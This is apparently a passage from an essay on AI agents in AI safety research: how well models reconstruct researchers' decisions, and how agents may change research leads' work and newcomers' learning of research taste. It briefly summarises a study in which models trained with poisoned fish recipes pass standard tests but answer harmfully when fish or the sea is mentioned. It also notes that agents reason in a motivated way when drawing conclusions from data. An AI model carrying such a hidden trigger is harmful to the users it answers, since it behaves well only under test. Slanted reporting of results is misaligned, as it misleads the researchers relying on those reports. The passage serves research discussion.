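| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

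Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, did at least as well as Fable 5 on every paper. Results varied more between papers than between models.

The models did worst on *Conditional Misalignment*. The paper's main finding is that models trained on ordinary recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes seem well behaved in standard tests but give harmful answers when a question mentions fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments connected this with inoculation prompting, a technique in which researchers tell a model to behave badly during training so that it behaves well without that instruction. None of the models being evaluated made this connection. When the researchers showed three of them one of these five experiments, the models found the most similar remaining one in only about a quarter of attempts.

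The models' own suggestions were often sensible, so this isn't necessarily a failure of taste. One was to test whether someone who knew nothing about the training could discover that fish triggered the bad behaviour. The study measures how closely a model's plan matches the one people followed, but different experiments could have made an equally good paper.

A critic in the comments also worried about the small number of papers and whether the researchers had got the models to perform as well as they could. The study had reported that Sonnet 4.6 and another model remembered *Alignment Pretraining*, so it left both out of the total of seven for that paper. The critic pointed out that this made little sense, since the paper came out after both models' training data ended. The researchers ran another check and agreed that memory probably hadn't affected the results.

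*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of AI research in general, tested agents on 152 papers from a leading conference. Agents had to propose an idea, given a general direction and the earlier work that a paper drew on. In separate tests, they planned the experiments given the paper's real idea, and wrote the paper given its results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with the original was 0.29 for their best idea, 0.36 for the experiments and 0.65 for the writing.

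The agents were better at identifying the broad problem than at finding the gap in earlier work or the method. In a sample of 20, 17 of their ideas mainly combined pieces of the papers they had read, and none of the human ideas did. But most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, because newer models might have been trained on the papers.

None of these studies used the newest models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. A more basic problem is that all three studies use researchers' choices as the standard, so a model that chose better problems than people do would score badly. When Wen and colleagues used actual results as the standard instead, a model trained on past outcomes predicted which of two ideas would work better more accurately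 than experts did.

People at OpenAI gave a similarly mixed account in interviews for the November report. They criticised agents' research judgement and said that the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they said Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

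AI can influence research direction without having better taste than people. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked for help improving it. If many research leads get their first list of options from the same few models, their teams' projects may be more similar than the leads realise.

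### Can agents bring leads back to experiments?

Agents could reduce the conflict between managing and hands-on research. A lead with an hour between meetings rarely has time to set up an experiment, but can describe one to an agent and look at the results that evening. The lead could also ask an agent to check the team's code for errors, which would help someone like Neel Nanda, who often doesn't read his trainees' code.

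OpenAI has some indirect evidence that researchers now need less help to run experiments. Several of its teams held regular sessions to help researchers with experiments that weren't working, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Needing less help should matter most to people who are out of practice, such as managers who haven't used the company's software for a year. OpenAI counts people who manage research projects as researchers, so some of the heavy users may be managers, but it gives no separate figures for them.

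Faster projects would also give leads more outcomes to learn from. If a team's projects take six weeks instead of twelve, its lead finds out twice as often whether a choice was good.

However, an agent's report is still second-hand, like a trainee's summary. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* cites work which found that agents are prone to motivated reasoning when they draw conclusions from data. A lead who reads only the agent's conclusions is still managing and hasn't really returned to research. Looking at the raw results takes longer, but it is probably what keeps the lead's judgement up to date.

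Agents may also make directing other people less attractive. In the earlier example, a lead needed a team of more than 12.5 people before directing was worth more than doing research. If agents tripled the lead's output but only doubled the team's, the threshold would rise to almost 19. A lead with twenty agents could also compete with the team much more effectively than William Shockley could.

No published study compares leads who run experiments through agents with leads who don't, so nobody knows whether agents improve their choice of problems.

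### How will newcomers learn research taste?

Junior researchers have usually started with the work that agents are now taking over, such as writing code, running many versions of an experiment and finding out why one failed. This work gives them quick feedback long before anyone trusts them to choose a project.

Hiring managers told MATS that they still want Iterators, who mainly run experiments, but expect AI to replace most of an Iterator's skills within a few years. So they increasingly look for Iterators who have excellent research taste or can develop their own ideas. If every employer hires only people who already have taste, fewer newcomers will get a job where they could learn it.

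Africa's advice to stop funding people who mainly implement experiments could have the same effect. It makes sense for a funder who wants the most research done in the next year or two, but it leaves open where the next senior researchers would come from. OpenAI's safety work has so far grown partly through new hires, so agents haven't stopped recruitment there, but the company hasn't reported how many of those hires were beginners.

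Newcomers may also talk less to experienced colleagues. When an agent fixes a broken experiment, the researcher saves an afternoon but doesn't meet the person who would once have helped. At Bell Labs, requests for help often gave researchers ideas for their own work. The emptier help sessions at OpenAI could therefore lead to fewer ideas, a loss that its productivity measures don't include, although this is a guess.

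On the other hand, agents could help people learn taste faster. If agents cut a newcomer's projects from eight weeks to two, they would see twelve outcomes in a 24-week fellowship instead of three. This could be a large advantage, because feedback on the choice of project is the slowest kind. Newcomers could also choose problems for themselves much earlier, since a bad choice would waste two weeks instead of two months.

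How much trainees learn probably depends on what they leave to the agent. A trainee can get the practice that Nanda and Chris Olah recommend by writing down a prediction, letting the agent run the experiment and then studying the raw results, but gets very little of it by asking the agent what to test and accepting its explanation. A fellowship could compare the two approaches by asking half of its trainees to record their predictions and later having experienced researchers rate everyone's proposals without knowing who wrote them.

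Nobody has measured whether researchers who begin their careers working with agents develop better or worse research taste. Any harm would take years to appear, because today's leads learned their judgement before agents could do this work. An organisation that stopped training beginners in 2026 might not notice the loss until it had to replace those leads.
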